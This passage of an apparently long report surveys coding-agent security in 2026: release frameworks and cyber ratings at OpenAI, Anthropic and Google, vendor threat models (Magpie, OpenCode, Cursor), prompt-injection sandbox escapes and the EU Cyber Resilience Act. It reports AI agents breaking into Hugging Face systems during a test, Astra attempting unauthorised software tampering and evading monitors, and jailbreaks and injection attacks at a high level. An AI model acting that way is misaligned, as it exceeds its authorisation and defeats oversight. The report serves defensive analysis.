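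Cutting the internet connection was stronger protection because it worked even when an attack fooled the model. If a line in a library's files hijacked Codex while it was working on the online shop's code, it could not send that code to anyone. It could still add harmful code to the fix, and OpenAI relied on the developer to notice that when reading the changes. The isolation also made Codex less useful, because once it had started on the discount-code bug, it could not look up the library's documentation or install a newer version.

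### Turning the network back on

OpenAI later let users decide, project by project, whether Codex could go online while it worked. They can allow or block specific sites, or allow full internet access. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), users said they understood the risks and wanted the choice, for instance because Codex might need a library they had forgotten to install. OpenAI warns users about prompt injection, leaked credentials and code whose licence restricts its use. It advises them to review the output carefully and to allow only trusted sites and safe types of request.

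OpenAI let users turn on internet access for Codex in response to customer feedback. Its explanation of the change gives no attack rate measured with access on, although at launch OpenAI had relied on the lack of a connection to protect against three of the four risks. Leaving access off by default was a sensible compromise, since only people with a reason to change the setting take on the extra risk. Codex also starts without network access when it runs on a user's own computer, and it can edit only the current project, though users can approve running a command outside the sandbox.

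### From test results to release conditions

OpenAI has a separate release procedure for large-scale misuse. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. An agent that leaks one shop's access keys falls far below that threshold, so a product could pass this procedure with a serious prompt injection problem.

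The framework tracks three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two levels. In cybersecurity they are:

- **High.** The model removes bottlenecks that now limit cyberattacks. It might automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, or automate the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice.
- **Critical.** Without human help, the model can find and exploit zero-days (flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about) in many well-defended critical systems. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal.

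A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. The 2025 framework also required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified which safeguards would be adequate.

The decision on a release goes through five steps:

1. Staff run automated tests, each with a score set in advance that suggests the model may have reached a level. They report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders.
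2. The group judges which level the model has reached, or asks for deeper testing, such as attacks by human experts.
3. For a High or Critical model, staff write a second report on how severe harm could happen, what would prevent it, how well those safeguards work and what risk remains.
4. The group recommends release, further tests or stronger safeguards.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides. A committee of OpenAI's board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

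The advisory group can't block a release. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without them. The central condition, that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, is also loose because no figure defines what is sufficient. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment" and noted that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out its response to Critical models. Still, OpenAI specified more in advance than Anthropic did for Claude in Chrome. Outsiders know which abilities call for extra safeguards and who is responsible for the decision.

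The 2025 version was more permissive than the one before. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released one. The clause about rivals is narrower than this suggests, because OpenAI may relax its safeguards only if doing so adds no meaningful risk overall, it announces the change, and its protection stays stronger than the rival's. OpenAI (2026) kept the 2025 version as the foundation when it published a further framework for new legal requirements in May 2026.

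### The first High rating in cybersecurity

The model behind the 2025 preview was below High in all three areas. In November 2025 OpenAI also rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High in cybersecurity, but expected rapid progress to continue. GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.3-Codex on hacking puzzles, attacks on simulated networks, and CVE-Bench, a benchmark of real flaws in web applications. It was the first model to pass the preset score on all three, so OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the High level. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it had, but treated it as High as a precaution.

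The step up from the previous model was small. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough. On CVE-Bench, the test of consistency, the older model scored 87% and the newer one 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three attempts out of 102. The new rating is therefore poor evidence of a sudden jump in what Codex could do, since any threshold will sometimes separate two models that barely differ. It was still reasonable for OpenAI to err on the side of caution.

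An outside test by Irregular, a security lab, supports that reading. Irregular has tested several of OpenAI's models, and the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agents at MIT, records its work in a system card for Codex. In its *Model Evaluation*, Irregular called the High rating "a conservative deployment posture" and found that GPT-5.3-Codex did well on narrow, well-defined tasks but completed none of the lab's long attack scenarios.

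Because of the rating, OpenAI restricted access to some of the model's abilities, though the model itself went on general release. Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI's list of safeguards, which included automated monitoring and "trusted access for advanced capabilities". Under this programme, security researchers and defenders vetted by OpenAI can get help that the model refuses to give other users. In July 2026 OpenAI used a similar arrangement for Codex Security, a tool that searches code for flaws. It published the tool's code but limited the scanning service behind it to approved customers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner*).

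### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical rating

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating, the highest in its framework, for its next model, Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September and released GPT-6 Astra to the public two days later. The rating had delayed the model by some weeks.

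It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its own rule to halt development. It had already paused some training for two weeks after its agents, during a security test, broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and restarted a large training run on 28 August. Both posts describe the controls OpenAI added, but neither sets out a general standard for Critical safeguards, which the rule required before development could continue. Outsiders can therefore see that OpenAI slowed down, but can't check its actions against a standard fixed beforehand.

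The evidence for the rating itself is fairly strong. In tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's experts gave Astra a goal and the source code of widely used software, but no hints. After 29 hours, Astra broke into a copy of a browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and it needed another 12 hours to defeat the official version. It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of an operating system within 12 hours.

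However, the definition refers to "many" systems, not two, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the success rate on hard challenges rose from 17% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to 39% for Astra, but neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult class.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), a December report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that both Astra models broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The newer model completed 12 runs, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and the network had no active defenders, so the result supports the Critical rating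 but doesn't show what the public version would refuse to do.

### What the public version withholds

Ordinary users can use Astra to write and repair code, but eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that the standard version refuses advanced security tasks, such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit (a program that shows a flaw is real). OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to these tasks, and planned to widen access through its Daybreak Blue programme.

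In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits under the standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue. For requests to imitate an attacker in security testing, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. Some limits remain even for approved users. In a separate test of advanced cyber tasks, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests.

The restrictions also hinder defenders outside the programme. If the developer at the online shop suspects that someone could break into the checkout page, standard Astra will almost never produce a working demonstration of the attack, which is often the surest way to check that a repair works. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would prevent some legitimate defensive work. The safeguards can also interrupt long tasks that have nothing to do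 with security.

The restriction works only if Astra and its monitors detect harmful requests. On OpenAI's collection of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% by itself, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate monitors check what the model lets through. Four outside companies tested the combined system and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own searches found some jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company introduced countermeasures before release. Its threat model for Astra also includes attackers who split a harmful project into innocent-looking requests across several accounts, and attackers who use accounts stolen from trusted users.

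Vetting users does not stop an agent from attacking without being asked. OpenAI tested for this by placing tempting targets around a very difficult hacking task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. In September, however, AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra made unauthorised attempts to tamper with software that others rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both results can be true, because a model can behave well in one kind of scenario and badly in another, but AISI's finding makes OpenAI's test less reassuring. OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers tell it to try.

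### Claude Mythos Preview and Gemini 4 Argon

In April 2026 Anthropic had gone further by withholding a whole model from the public. According to the government technology news site MeriTalk, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days in major operating systems, browsers and other software, and that attackers could use the same ability. In an outside test that supported this concern, AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

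Anthropic gave the model to a group of partners for defensive work. The eleven it named included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that develop or maintain critical software, so they could scan their own systems and open-source code.

Anthropic said it did not intend to make Mythos Preview generally available. It wanted to develop safeguards that would let people use models of this class safely. It loosened the restriction with later models, opening Fable to everyone and Mythos to approved organisations. OpenAI's arrangement for Astra is similar.

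Google restricted its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, to trusted testers on 30 September 2026. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google was withholding it from the public "for now". Google has since opened Argon to paying customers, so the restriction lasted at most about two months.

A restriction like this is easier to judge if the vendor says what will end it. Anthropic named a general condition, better safeguards. OpenAI likewise plans to allow more advanced work on Astra as its safeguards become more precise and its checks on users stronger. OpenAI gave no test score or date for the next step, so outsiders can't tell whether better safeguards or commercial pressure will lead to wider access.

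### Objections to restricted access

Kale (2026), in *The waitlist is not the control*, argued that a vendor's approval does not make a company ready for a model that finds unknown flaws. A customer the vendor trusts may still use the tool carelessly. An approved bank, for example, might give the agent far too many privileges or let a thief take over an employee's account. Someone could then use the model from inside the bank's network.

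OpenAI keeps some safeguards in place after admitting users. Individuals must turn on stronger account security before they can use Daybreak Blue, and OpenAI continues to monitor activity and block the most dangerous requests. These measures make a stolen account less useful. They don't limit which of the bank's own systems the agent can reach, so the bank still needs a sandbox, narrow credentials and someone to watch what the agent does.

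Early access also favours large firms. Most of Anthropic's named partners are among the biggest companies in technology, security or finance, and they could start looking for flaws while smaller competitors waited. This choice makes sense for security, because a flaw in a popular operating system puts far more people at risk than a flaw in one shop's checkout page. The same is true of flaws in widely used open-source libraries, but the volunteers who maintain them rarely have a contact at an AI company.

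Anthropic has extended access to 40 further organisations and committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. OpenAI lets individuals verify their identity and request access, and is expanding availability in phases. These steps partly answer the objection, but small organisations may still get access later than large ones, when some of the advantage of having it early has gone.

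Competitors can shorten that advantage for everyone. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed similarly to Mythos Preview in AISI's tests. OpenAI could at least monitor GPT-5.5 and refuse requests, but nobody can do that for an open-weight model, because people can download it, run it on their own machines and remove its safeguards.

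In AISI's cyber tests, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models in 2025, and AISI has since measured smaller gaps. If the 2025 gap applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model with similar abilities would appear between October 2026 and February 2027. This estimate is rough because AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps.

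Anthropic and OpenAI both justify restricted access as a way to give defenders a head start. OpenAI wants defenders to "identify and address vulnerabilities before attackers do", and a delay of a few months can help even if other models catch up afterwards. The benefit depends on how quickly maintainers can fix the flaws and users can install the fixes. Mythos Preview alone found thousands of flaws, many of them critical, so maintainers may need help beyond early access to a model that finds more.

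## OpenCode, Apache Magpie and Cursor on what a threat model rules out

The threat lists from Microsoft and GitHub mostly describe attacks the companies try to stop. They are less clear about which attacks the companies leave to the user. This matters when someone reports a flaw, because the report can be out of scope no matter how much damage the attack could do. Apache Magpie defines its scope in great detail and OpenCode in a few lines. Cursor has explained much of its position only in replies to researchers.

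### What Magpie's threat model contains

Apache Magpie is a set of instructions and small programs that help maintainers of open-source projects with work such as reviewing code and handling security reports. They run it inside a coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex. The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts Magpie, encourages its projects to publish a security model. Users then know what to expect, and maintainers can quickly tell whether a reported behaviour is a flaw. The model can be very short. Apache Commons, a group of code libraries, simply warns in its model that hostile input is unsafe unless the documentation states otherwise.

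The first threat model in Apache Magpie (2026), from May 2026, covered only the tools for security reports. The project extended it to everything else in October. A maintainer settled most of the open questions in November, when Magpie was still well short of version 1.0.

The scope section of Magpie's threat model lists each family of components and whether the project supports it. The threat model excludes the agent's sandbox, which Magpie configures but another vendor builds, and any computer that an attacker already controls. It treats the maintainer at the keyboard as trusted. It describes the language model as a "semi-trusted executor" because outside text can steer the model, which also makes mistakes.

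The document then sorts everything Magpie reads into twelve kinds of input and states how far to trust each. Some examples:

| Input | Trusted? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Emails, bug reports and proposed code | No | Outsiders write them |
| Settings committed to the project | Yes | They went through review |
| Files that the agent can write | No | Injected text may have steered the agent |
| A repository the maintainer has opened but not adopted | No | Opening it must not be enough to install an attacker's code |
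| Responses from GitHub | Only as to where they came from | The content may be a stranger's |

Magpie's threat model covers eight kinds of attacker or accident, including a malicious bug reporter, a compromised library, a careless insider and an agent that tries to follow instructions in hostile text it has read. It excludes a malicious maintainer, a malicious model provider and anyone who can already run programs under the maintainer's account.

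The threat model then lists 36 properties claimed for Magpie, including that it drafts emails but never sends them, and that it never runs a bug reporter's code directly on the maintainer's computer. Each claim has a severity level, a description of what a violation would look like and, where needed, conditions. For example, the claim that Magpie asks before changing anything holds only if the user leaves the agent's permission prompts on. These are promises, not test results. One of them is a check that nobody has tampered with an installed version. The document states that for Magpie itself, the agent does this check by following written instructions, with no code to enforce it.

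Magpie also lists 17 properties it does not provide. It doesn't guarantee that the model will follow Magpie's instructions. Its list of permitted internet addresses can't stop data from leaving through a permitted site. One column, headed "false friend", names features a reader could mistake for protection. For instance, a program called agent-guard checks certain commands before they run, but it isn't a sandbox and doesn't stop a command from reading private keys. This column may be the most useful part for ordinary users, because people who overestimate a control may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

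### How Magpie sorts a new report

The last part is a procedure for deciding what to do with a reported flaw. A maintainer goes down this list and stops at the first line that applies:

1. The project has already recorded the behaviour as harmless. (This record is still empty.)
2. The report concerns an unsupported component.
3. It depends on an unsupported setting.
4. The fault lies in another product that Magpie used as documented.
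5. The attacker would need to control a trusted input.
6. The attacker would need an ability that the model excludes.
7. Magpie has disclaimed the property.
8. The report shows a broken promise, so it is valid.
9. Nothing above applies, so the model has a gap and the maintainers must look further.

If someone reports that a supported Magpie tool can be made to send a login token to the wrong website, the report is valid and its severity is critical. Magpie's threat model includes attackers on the network, no disclaimer applies, and the project has promised to protect such tokens.

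Each of the first seven lines closes a report, and all seven come before the question of whether Magpie broke a promise, so a single overly broad disclaimer could lead to a real flaw being dismissed. Magpie guards against this partly by requiring any claim used to close a report to rest on the project's documentation or a maintainer's recorded answer. Its threat model also covers attacks on the threat model itself. For example, someone whose report was rejected might plant a comment claiming that the team considers the reported behaviour normal, hoping that later reports will be rejected too.

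### The backtest

Before publication, Magpie also tried the procedure on its own history by sorting about 40 past items blind, using only the draft. The items were issues, code changes and automated scanner alerts, because Magpie had never published a security advisory.

Magpie's draft threat model would have dismissed three problems that the project had fixed. One was in a tool for testing Magpie's instructions. The tool could be made to access files outside its sandbox, but the draft listed such development tools as unsupported. The other two fell under disclaimers that were written for weak controls but were broad enough to cover stronger ones. The maintainers narrowed all three passages. A review then found two more that were too broad, including a rule that could have dismissed a case in which a malicious library escaped Magpie's own containment. After these changes, the threat model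 would not have dismissed any of the fixed problems. The exercise also turned up fixed problems that no promise in the threat model covered, so Magpie added five promises for them.

This is a good test of whether the wording matches what the maintainers have treated as a flaw. But the final result of zero wrongful dismissals is weaker evidence than the first run, because the maintainers had revised the document until those same items passed. The first run dismissed about three items in 40, or 7.5%, which is a rough estimate of how often the draft would have rejected similar flaws. The revised version should do better, but only new reports can show by how much. Even if 40 new items had all passed, the true share of wrongful dismissals could still be as high as about 7%, at the 95% confidence level.

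The backtest also treats the project's past decisions as correct, so flaws that nobody reported, or that the maintainers wrongly rejected, can't count against the model. A model that accepted every report would pass perfectly but be useless for sorting them. Nor does the backtest check whether Magpie works as the project now claims, and in many of the 40 items it had not.

This check is more valuable when a project repeats it, and Magpie requires it for every later change to the threat model. If a new disclaimer would dismiss a flaw that the project once fixed, the maintainers have to narrow the disclaimer before adding it. This makes it hard for the project to quietly disclaim a whole class of flaws.

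### OpenCode's short disclaimer

OpenCode is an open-source coding agent that runs on the user's own computer. OpenCode's *Security*, a file in its repository, states that the agent is not sandboxed. Permission prompts are meant to keep users aware of what the agent is doing, and are "not designed to provide security isolation". The file advises users who need isolation to run OpenCode in a container or a virtual machine.

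The file rules out reports about five things: what someone can do through OpenCode's server mode once the user has turned it on, sandbox escapes (since there is no sandbox), how model providers handle data, how outside MCP servers behave, and malicious configuration files.

Few vendors are this direct about permission prompts. Anthropic makes a similar point in its documentation for Claude Code. In manual mode, Claude Code uses a prompt to limit writing outside the project folder, so a command the user approves can still write anywhere the user can. But Anthropic also offers a sandbox, as does the code editor Zed, whose documentation warns that the sandbox can't help if the user grants the agent too much access.

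OpenCode's exclusion for server mode would not have covered a flaw in versions before 1.0.216, because users had not chosen to turn the server on. Those versions started it automatically and without a password, and a website could use it to run commands on the user's computer. OSV's *CVE-2026-22812*, an entry in a public database of open-source flaws, gives the flaw a severity of 8.8 out of 10, and OpenCode has fixed it.

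The exclusion for configuration files is harder to defend. Santilli's *The repository that runs code* reported that OpenCode 1.1.25 ran programs named in a project's configuration file without asking the user. The maintainers replied, "This is not covered by our threat model." Santilli found them professional and respected their position, but published the report because most users probably don't know about the risk.

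The file's reason for this exclusion is that users control their own configuration, which is true of settings they write themselves. But suppose the developer at the online shop downloads a free checkout template and starts OpenCode in its folder. A stranger wrote the template's configuration, and the developer may not know it exists. For this reason, Magpie treats an unfamiliar repository as hostile. Anthropic similarly treated it as a flaw when Claude Code used a project's settings before the user had agreed to trust the folder.

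OpenCode's disclaimer is probably enough for an experienced developer who reads the security file. It is accurate, the program is free, and the advice to use a container is sound. The maintainers also have limited time, and they ban anyone who submits an AI-generated security report because they receive more than they can review.

But OpenCode is available to everyone, and a security file mainly reaches people who are looking for flaws. Other users see the permission prompts, which look like protection. As Santilli puts it, "documentation that developers don't read doesn't protect them". A notice the first time OpenCode starts would reach far more people. Having OpenCode ask users before it runs anything from an unfamiliar project would also protect those who ignore notices. Either change would be much easier to build than a sandbox.

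### Cursor and the two sandbox flaws

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, did have a sandbox, but in early 2026 its maker briefly treated two ways to escape it as outside its responsibility. *DuneSlide* (Ravia, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company Cato Networks found that hostile text in a web search result, or in data from a connected tool, could lead the agent to write files outside the project. An attacker could use this to disable the sandbox and take over the computer.

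Cato reported both flaws on 19 February 2026, and Cursor rejected the reports four days later. According to Ravia, it did so because its threat model did not account for the misuse of MCP servers, even ordinary ones such as the official server for Linear, a project-tracking tool. On 26 February, Cato contacted Cursor's security team directly, and the team reopened the reports. Cursor fixed both flaws in version 3.0, released on 2 April.

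Ravia gives both flaws a severity of 9.8 out of 10. Intruder's *CVE-2026-50549*, a page on the second flaw, lists 9.8 under version 3.1 of the standard scoring system and 9.3 under version 4.0. The US National Vulnerability Database also shows 9.3 for the first flaw (NVD's *CVE-2026-50548 Detail*). Both scores count as critical. They reflect how much an attacker could do and how few obstacles they would face, but not how often the model would follow the injected text, so they are a weak guide to how likely an attack was to succeed.

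The flaws did not change between the rejection and the reopening. Cursor had first dismissed them after classifying them by the source of the hostile text. That was a poor reason even on its own terms, since the text could also arrive through a web search. More importantly, a sandbox is supposed to limit the damage after something has fooled the agent, and the source of the text does not affect whether the sandbox does that. Magpie's reviewers caught a similar mistake when they narrowed the rule about malicious libraries.

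Users could not have predicted Cursor's first answer from its documentation. The October 2025 version of Cursor's *Agent Security* names prompt injection as a risk and describes limits on what the agent can do as the main protection. It says users must approve each MCP connection and, by default, each use of a connected tool. It does not mention that Cursor might decline to fix a sandbox escape if the attack came through a tool the user had approved.

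### A shared responsibility model

The Cato case was one of several in which Cursor and a researcher disagreed about scope.

| Flaw | What the attacker needed | Cursor's first position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of Cursor's macOS permissions (2025) | Access to the user's computer | Outside the threat model | Cursor decided not to fix it |
| Two sandbox escapes (Cato, February 2026) | Hostile text that the agent would read | Outside the threat model | Fixed in version 3.0 |
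| Running a program hidden in a project (Mindgard, July 2026) | A malicious project that the user opens on Windows | Outside the bug bounty | Fixed in August 2026 |

The exclusion in the macOS case, recorded in NVD's *CVE-2025-9190 Detail*, is fairly common. Magpie also excludes attackers who can already run programs under the user's account. But the security consultant Adam Shostack pointed out in *Publish your threat model!*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, that outsiders couldn't tell whether Cursor had chosen this exclusion before the report or come up with it afterwards as a justification. With a dated threat model, they could have told which.

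The third dispute lasted much longer. According to Mindgard's *Cursor 0day*, the company spent seven months trying to get a response to its report. Cursor's bounty programme first closed the report as out of scope, then reopened it and reproduced the flaw after Mindgard objected. The Hacker News (2026) reports that during those months Cursor published an advisory for a different sandbox escape that also involved Git, the program that keeps a project's history. Mindgard published everything on 14 July 2026.

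Cursor replied the next day in *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026), apologising for leaving the researcher without an answer but defending the decision on scope. It said it operates under a "shared responsibility model", in which customers decide which projects, outside content, MCP servers and tools to bring in, and that flaws that depend on malicious material already being there "generally fall outside" the bounty. A company can still fix a flaw that it won't pay a reward for, and Cursor fixed this one the following month. *CVE-2026-63093* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the flaw 8.8.

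Taken literally, Cursor's rule would exclude almost every prompt injection, because the hostile text always arrives in a project, a web page or a connected tool. It would also exclude the two flaws Cato reported, which Cursor had fixed three months earlier. A backtest like Magpie's would have exposed this problem. The word "generally" lets Cursor make exceptions, but it also keeps researchers from knowing in advance whether a report will count.

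Shared responsibility also requires that customers have a practical way to do their part. Cursor recommended Workspace Trust, which opens unfamiliar projects in a restricted mode. Cursor's security page, as Tech Dev Notes (2026) copied it in June, says that Workspace Trust is off by default and that restricted mode "breaks AI features". It recommends a basic text editor for projects that customers don't trust. So a customer who wants protection from a malicious project in Cursor mostly has to give up its AI features. Similarly, people who declined to trust a folder in Antigravity could not use the agent at all. The Stack's *Cursor says seven-month unresolved bug is not its responsibility* puts Cursor's reported user base at more than a million people a day, many of whom must sometimes open code they haven't checked.

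### Does a published threat model help attackers?

In *Publish Your Threat Models!*, Kohnfelder and Shostack (2025) expect customers to gain more than attackers when a company publishes its threat model, though they concede that publication may make a missing protection easier to find and exploit. The usual objection is that a published threat model shows attackers where to strike. They reply that it describes how the designers protected a product, not how to break into it, and that if a passage would give attackers real help, the product probably has a flaw that needs fixing. They add that companies can remove trade secrets and internal details first, and that determined attackers will study the product anyway.

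In *Should We Publish Threat Models?*, Mavaddat doubts that removing details solves the problem. A model specific enough to help customers may also reveal which threats the company considers least urgent and what the product does when a control fails. Mavaddat argues that little of use may remain once those details are removed. Neither side has measured the effect. Kohnfelder and Shostack describe theirs as a position paper and leave the testing to later work.

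Magpie's document contains the kind of detail that worries Mavaddat. It discloses that agent-guard lets a command through if the guard malfunctions, and that changes to Magpie's main code currently don't need a second person's approval. The second fact might well be useful to an attacker, but a capable one could have found both weaknesses already, because Magpie's code and settings are public. A maintainer choosing how to install Magpie would be much less likely to look for them, but after reading the document can choose the signed release, which Magpie recommends where the origin of the code matters.

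Cursor's code isn't public, so it would give away more by publishing its internal design than an open-source project would. But its users mainly need to know which attacks it expects them to handle, and Cursor could tell them that without publishing the design. A statement that malicious projects are users' responsibility might suggest to attackers that such flaws will stay open for a while, but Cato and Mindgard found theirs without one. Attackers can test their own copy of the product until something works, but most users can't do this, so they have no good way to discover a missing protection before they rely on it. A user who knew about the exclusion could turn on Workspace Trust or open unfamiliar code in a virtual machine.

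The case for secrecy is stronger for flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Magpie holds back any entry that would have to describe such a flaw. Users lose little, since the product's general limits remain public.

Mavaddat's other concern, that customers will mistake intentions for guarantees, is harder to dismiss. Cursor's June security page said that terminal commands need the user's approval by default. But Cursor's *LLM Safety and Controls* lists Auto-review as the default in version 3.6 and later, and Auto-review runs some commands without asking and lets a classifier decide on others. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026) dates the documentation of that default to the same week. Someone who relied on the security page would have expected a prompt that might never come. Both pages warn that such controls are best-effort, as Anthropic does for auto mode, but that warning is of little use if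 the page is wrong about which control is on.

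## What governments require or ask for before release

Cursor, Google and the other vendors decided for themselves what to check before release and how much to publish. From 11 December 2027, when most of the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) starts to apply, they will have to assess and document a product's security risks before releasing it in the EU. The US government has relied mainly on requests and voluntary commitments, which concern AI models more than the tools built on them.

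### Which tools the Act covers

The Act covers hardware and software that connect, even indirectly, to a device or network. It also covers free software that a company supplies as part of its business, so it would apply to a free preview such as Antigravity.

Whether the Act covers a tool depends partly on where the tool runs. The European Commission approved guidance on the Act in July 2026. According to *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, an independent summary from cyberresilienceact.eu, downloaded apps and browser extensions count as products, but web apps that people use only through a browser generally don't. On that reading, the Act applies to Claude Code, Cursor and Claude in Chrome. GitHub's Copilot coding agent is harder to classify because it runs on GitHub's servers. The Act covers a maker's servers when a product needs them for one of its functions, so whether it covers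 the agent may depend on whether the customer starts it from an installed editor or from GitHub's website.

Open-source tools are largely exempt if their makers earn nothing from them. Foundations that support open-source software meant for commercial use have lighter duties, which may apply to the Apache Software Foundation and Magpie.

### From risk assessment to release

A manufacturer has to do four things before release:

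1. Assess the risks of the product's intended use and of other uses it can reasonably foresee. The assessment must consider the conditions of use, what needs protection and how long people will use the product.
2. Work out which of 13 security requirements apply and how the product meets them. The manufacturer must justify in writing any that it considers inapplicable.
3. Put the assessment in a technical file with a description of the design, test reports and its procedures for handling flaws.
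4. Check the product against the requirements, sign a declaration that it complies, and add the CE mark, the label for products that meet EU rules.

Most manufacturers can do the final check themselves. The Act sets stricter procedures for some products, including browsers, so a browser with a built-in agent, such as OpenAI's Atlas, would probably have to follow them. A code editor would not have to follow them just because it contains a browser.

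No authority has to approve an ordinary product's file before release, and the Act sets no maximum attack success rate. Its general standard is "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks", which leaves about as much room for judgement as OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" severe risks.

Two of the 13 requirements are more specific. A product must have a secure default configuration and no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it reaches the market. Antigravity might have failed both in November 2025. Google's recommended setting let the agent decide when to ask for approval, and the editor contained flaws that Rehberger had already described publicly in Windsurf.

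The European Union's rule on known vulnerabilities, read literally, could keep every agent that is susceptible to prompt injection off the EU market. The EU defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, and vendors admit that prompt injection still sometimes works on their products.

That outcome is unlikely, because the 13 requirements apply on the basis of the risk assessment. The Act also counts a flaw as exploitable only if an adversary could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions". A vendor with a good sandbox and narrow permissions could argue that the remaining weakness doesn't meet that test, and would have a much stronger case than a vendor that relies on warnings. No court has had to decide this question yet, since the requirement doesn't apply until December 2027.

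### What authorities and the public can see

| Information | Authorities | Users and the public |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment, design description and test reports | On a reasoned request | No |
| List of software components | On a reasoned request | Only if the manufacturer chooses |
| Intended purpose and security properties | Yes | Yes, with the product |
| Known or foreseeable circumstances that may lead to significant security risks | Yes | Yes, with the product |
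| Where to report a flaw, and the policy on disclosing flaws | Yes | Yes, with the product |
| Date when security support ends | Yes | Yes, at the time of purchase |
| Flaws the manufacturer has fixed | Yes | Yes, once an update is available, though the manufacturer may wait until users can install it |

The public has no right to see the risk assessment, the part most like a threat model. The closest substitute is the duty to tell users about significant risks. If the Act had applied, Google would probably have had to tell users at launch much of what is on its known-issues page. GitHub might have had to explain at launch that traffic to connected MCP tools bypasses Copilot's firewall, if that risk counts as significant.

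The information a vendor provides must be clear and must let people install and use the product securely. A general warning that an agent can make mistakes would hardly do that.

The technical file could also settle disputes about what a vendor knew at release. Shostack complained that outsiders couldn't tell whether Cursor had excluded an attack before or after a researcher reported it. An authority could check this in the file if the manufacturer had kept the original version, but the researcher still could not.

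### A free preview that lasts a year

The Act makes an exception for unfinished software. Under Article 4(3), EU countries may not block software that fails to comply with the Act if it meets two conditions:

- The manufacturer makes it available only for the limited period that testing requires.
- It carries a visible sign stating that it does not comply with the Act and will not be available for purposes other than testing.

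Under the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, the manufacturer should also assess the risks first, meet the security requirements as far as possible, and not force users to upgrade to a test version. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), which are not binding, give alpha and beta versions as examples and allow them "only for the time necessary to test" the software and gather feedback. Neither document sets a maximum number of days or users.

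Suppose a company offers a coding agent as a free public preview for a year, and several million people use it. The Act applies even though the preview is free. Calling it a "preview" or warning about data theft, as Antigravity does, is not enough, because the sign must state that the software does not comply. The company also can't continue the preview after it has finished testing.

It is unclear whether a year is too long. The company could argue it needs many users to find attacks too rare for a small pilot. If a hostile page appears once in a million sessions, a million people with 20 sessions each would encounter about 20 such pages in total. But attackers keep inventing new methods, so the same argument could justify a preview that never ends. The company would have a better case if it could show what it was still testing and what result would end the test.

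It is also unclear whether people who use the preview for their daily work count as testers. The company may learn from their feedback, but if it also advertises the agent for commercial projects, it weakens its claim that the software is available only for testing. A year-long preview on this scale would be hard to defend, though the text doesn't rule it out. The company might end such a preview before any regulator intervenes, because many business customers would hesitate to install software with a compulsory sign saying it doesn't comply with EU law.

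### Current dates and updates to existing products

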